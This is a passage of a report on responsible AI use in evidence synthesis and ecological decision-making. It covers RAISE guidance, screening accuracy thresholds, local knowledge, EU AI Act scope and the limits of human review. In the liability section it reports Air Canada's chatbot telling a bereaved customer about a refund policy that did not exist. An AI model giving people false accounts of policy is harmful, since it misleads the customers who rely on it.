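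Researchers who use AI are accountable for that decision, for their findings and for any errors, including the AI's. They should also disclose when AI makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether a study is relevant, how strong the evidence is or what a plain-language summary should say. They generally don't need to mention help with spelling or grammar.

The disclosure gives the tool's name and version, the date, the purpose, the known limitations and any interest the researchers have in the tool. It also explains how they tested it. If a consultant's report on gantries followed the same rules, it would have to state that a chatbot had suggested the verdict and explain how the consultant had checked it.

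The position builds on more detailed guidance called RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis). Thomas and Hair, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, describe duties for everyone involved. For example, developers should be open about their tools' limitations, and organisations should monitor how their staff use AI. Researchers assess each tool, then use it, use it with extra safeguards or reject it.

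Flemyng says in *Right tool, right job* that all tools based on large language models currently need the extra safeguards. A person has to check the output of tasks such as drafting text, while researchers have to test the tool within their own review before using it for tasks such as choosing studies or extracting data. Reasons to reject a tool include a lack of published tests in a relevant setting, evidence that comes only from the developer, and terms that let the developer train on users' material with no way to opt out. A current general chatbot would probably be rejected as an adviser on conservation actions because it lacks published tests in that setting.

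Researchers haven't agreed on how accurate a tool must be. CESAR, a Cochrane project that will test AI tools on about 15 review updates, has set its own limits in advance. It will stop using a screening tool if the tool finds fewer than 80% of the relevant studies, or if the 95% confidence interval for that rate (the range of true rates that fit the results) lies entirely below 95%. A tool that found 180 of 200 relevant studies would have to stop, but one that found 18 of 20 could continue, because with so small a sample its true rate might still be above 95%.

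The two limits for data extraction are 92% and 97%. Although the measures aren't identical, the Cambridge living database's 97% would meet the limits for screening, while GPT-4o's 65% on the coastal wetland papers would fall far short of the limits for extraction.

RAISE reflects expert consensus, drawn from surveys and consultation among specialists, and has not been tested as a way to reduce errors. It is meant for people who write reviews. Grainger and Singsaas's *Guide to Using AI in Literature Searching and Screening for Evidence Syntheses* gives more practical advice to people who search and screen the literature, but it is still a draft.

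### Principles for applied ecology

Ammar, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and decision support in applied ecology*, propose similar principles for people who use AI to inform ecological decisions. Three of the researchers work at Natural England, the government's conservation adviser, but the paper isn't official guidance from the agency.

They want organisations to retest a tool before using it in a new setting, and to agree in advance with its users how many errors of each kind are acceptable. They also recommend using collections of evidence that people maintain and check, rather than the open web. Developers should report accuracy separately for different species and regions, and warn users when a question falls outside what they have tested. Such a warning would help a planner in Kenya, but chatbots rarely give one.

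The paper's main example is the British Bat Survey. Volunteers put out sound recorders, and software called BatDetect2 identifies bats from their calls. Ecologists check the uncertain identifications, especially of rare species, and the developers use the corrected records to improve the software. The results help estimate national population trends. The survey also gets permission from volunteers and landowners, filters the sound to avoid recording people's speech, and publishes its methods every year.

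BatDetect2's output is much easier to check than a chatbot's. An ecologist can check a doubtful identification against the original recording, but can't use a recording to settle whether a bypass needs an underpass. Ammar and colleagues also give no figures for how many errors the survey's checks prevent. Saving experts' time for doubtful cases would suit chatbots too, if users could tell which answers were doubtful.

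Ammar and colleagues divide responsibility among researchers, charities, government agencies, funders, journals and policymakers. All of these groups influence how people use AI, but this division does not settle who is accountable for a particular bad decision. The planner's employer could more easily adopt the joint position's rule and make a named person accountable for each recommendation, whether or not a chatbot helped to write it.

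### Local and Indigenous knowledge

Chatbots miss knowledge that nobody has digitised, so Berger-Tal and colleagues warn that relying only on AI could make conservation less effective locally and widen the divide between conservation agencies and communities. Before planting trees on the savanna, the manager could ask herders whether the land was ever forest, how often it burns and where animals graze.

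This safeguard is based on expert opinion, but the reasoning is strong. Herders didn't learn about the land from the training text that language models share, so their mistakes should overlap less with the models'. Herders also have their own interests, and farmers may want something different from the same land, so the manager should ask more than one group.

AI can also help bring in local evidence. Berger-Tal and colleagues describe a review of community fisheries in the Pacific Islands for which an AI tool quickly suggested search terms in languages other than English, and these led the researchers to articles they had missed. Berger-Tal and colleagues advise having a proficient speaker check such terms before using them.

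Ammar and colleagues point out that Indigenous peoples and local communities often supply data for training AI but have little control over those data and get little benefit. They recommend applying the FAIR and CARE principles together. FAIR data are findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable, which favours openness. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics, and gives communities a say in how others use their data.

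These aims can conflict. Publishing the location of a rare animal's den makes the record more useful to researchers but also helps poachers. The manager should agree with the herders on what to write down and who may see it, and shouldn't paste their accounts into a chatbot without permission.

### Who is liable for a false answer?

PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes a Canadian case from 2024. Air Canada's chatbot told a bereaved customer, Jake Moffatt, that it was possible to buy a full-fare ticket and claim a discount afterwards, but the airline had no such policy. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and held the airline liable.

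The case suggests that a council could be held responsible for what the chatbot on its website tells the public. It doesn't show that OpenAI would have to compensate a planner who asked ChatGPT about gantries, and the ruling doesn't bind courts in other countries.

The planner's position is closer to that of the officials and lawyers who put invented references into their documents. In both the US health case and the English extradition case, the organisations that used the references had to answer for them in court.

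### Does the EU AI Act cover conservation decisions?

The European Union's AI Act sets extra requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including human oversight. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. Environmental decisions aren't among them, and the list is exhaustive, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

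The closest entry for the planner is road traffic, which comes under critical infrastructure. It covers only safety components, such as software that adjusts traffic lights, and only if their user is a road authority or operator that the state has identified as critical. Safety here means preventing physical harm to people or property, so advice on getting bats across a road wouldn't qualify. If objectors challenged the bypass in court, an AI system designed to help the judge research the law would be high-risk, even though the planner's use of a chatbot was not.

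A general chatbot might still count as high-risk because of its other uses. The European Commission's draft guidelines treat a system as intended for high-risk uses if the developer presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. The developer would then have to meet the Act's requirements, which might indirectly help a planner. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

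The requirements for systems on the list don't apply yet either. National Law Review reports that an amendment moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Commission can add uses to the list if they meet conditions in the Act. A planner in the EU still has to comply with the laws that protect bats, whatever tool helped write the report.

### Will people actually check?

A rule that a person must review every answer can become a formality. Reviewers get tired, and automation bias affects even experts. A better rule gives reviewers a specific task, such as finding the passage that supports each claim, and asks them for their own view before they see the chatbot's. Warnings about accuracy can also help, as they did for doctors using ChatGPT. Under EU law, a developer can't take a system out of the high-risk category simply by requiring human review.

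Checking can also use up the time that AI saves. Berger-Tal and colleagues cite research in which language models made screening papers up to six times as fast. At that speed, a 60-hour job would take 10 hours, so a team that spent 20 hours testing the tool would still save 30. But a 12-hour job would take 2 hours, and with the same testing it would take the team 10 hours longer than working without the tool. Flemyng considers persistent inefficiency a reason to stop using a tool. For the gantry question, the planner may save more time going straight to the database.

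If an organisation bans chatbots because that is simpler, staff who can't afford consultants or journal subscriptions might have no evidence at all, or might use chatbots in secret. Makhlouf, Leiker and colleagues observe in *Situating AI in Environmental Science* that inconsistent rules already encourage students to conceal their use of AI. FHI 360's *Why we need to explore the use of AI in evidence synthesis* quotes James Thomas, a RAISE co-author, warning that decision-makers will increasingly rely on less accurate AI summaries because they arrive in time.

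A ban has some merit, because a false answer can do more harm than no answer, and poorly funded staff, who may be unable to open paywalled papers, are the least able to check. A reasonable compromise would let staff use chatbots to find and translate studies, but require source checks and a named person's approval for any decision that would be costly or hard to reverse. Funders could help make this workable by paying for journal access and a local ecologist's time.
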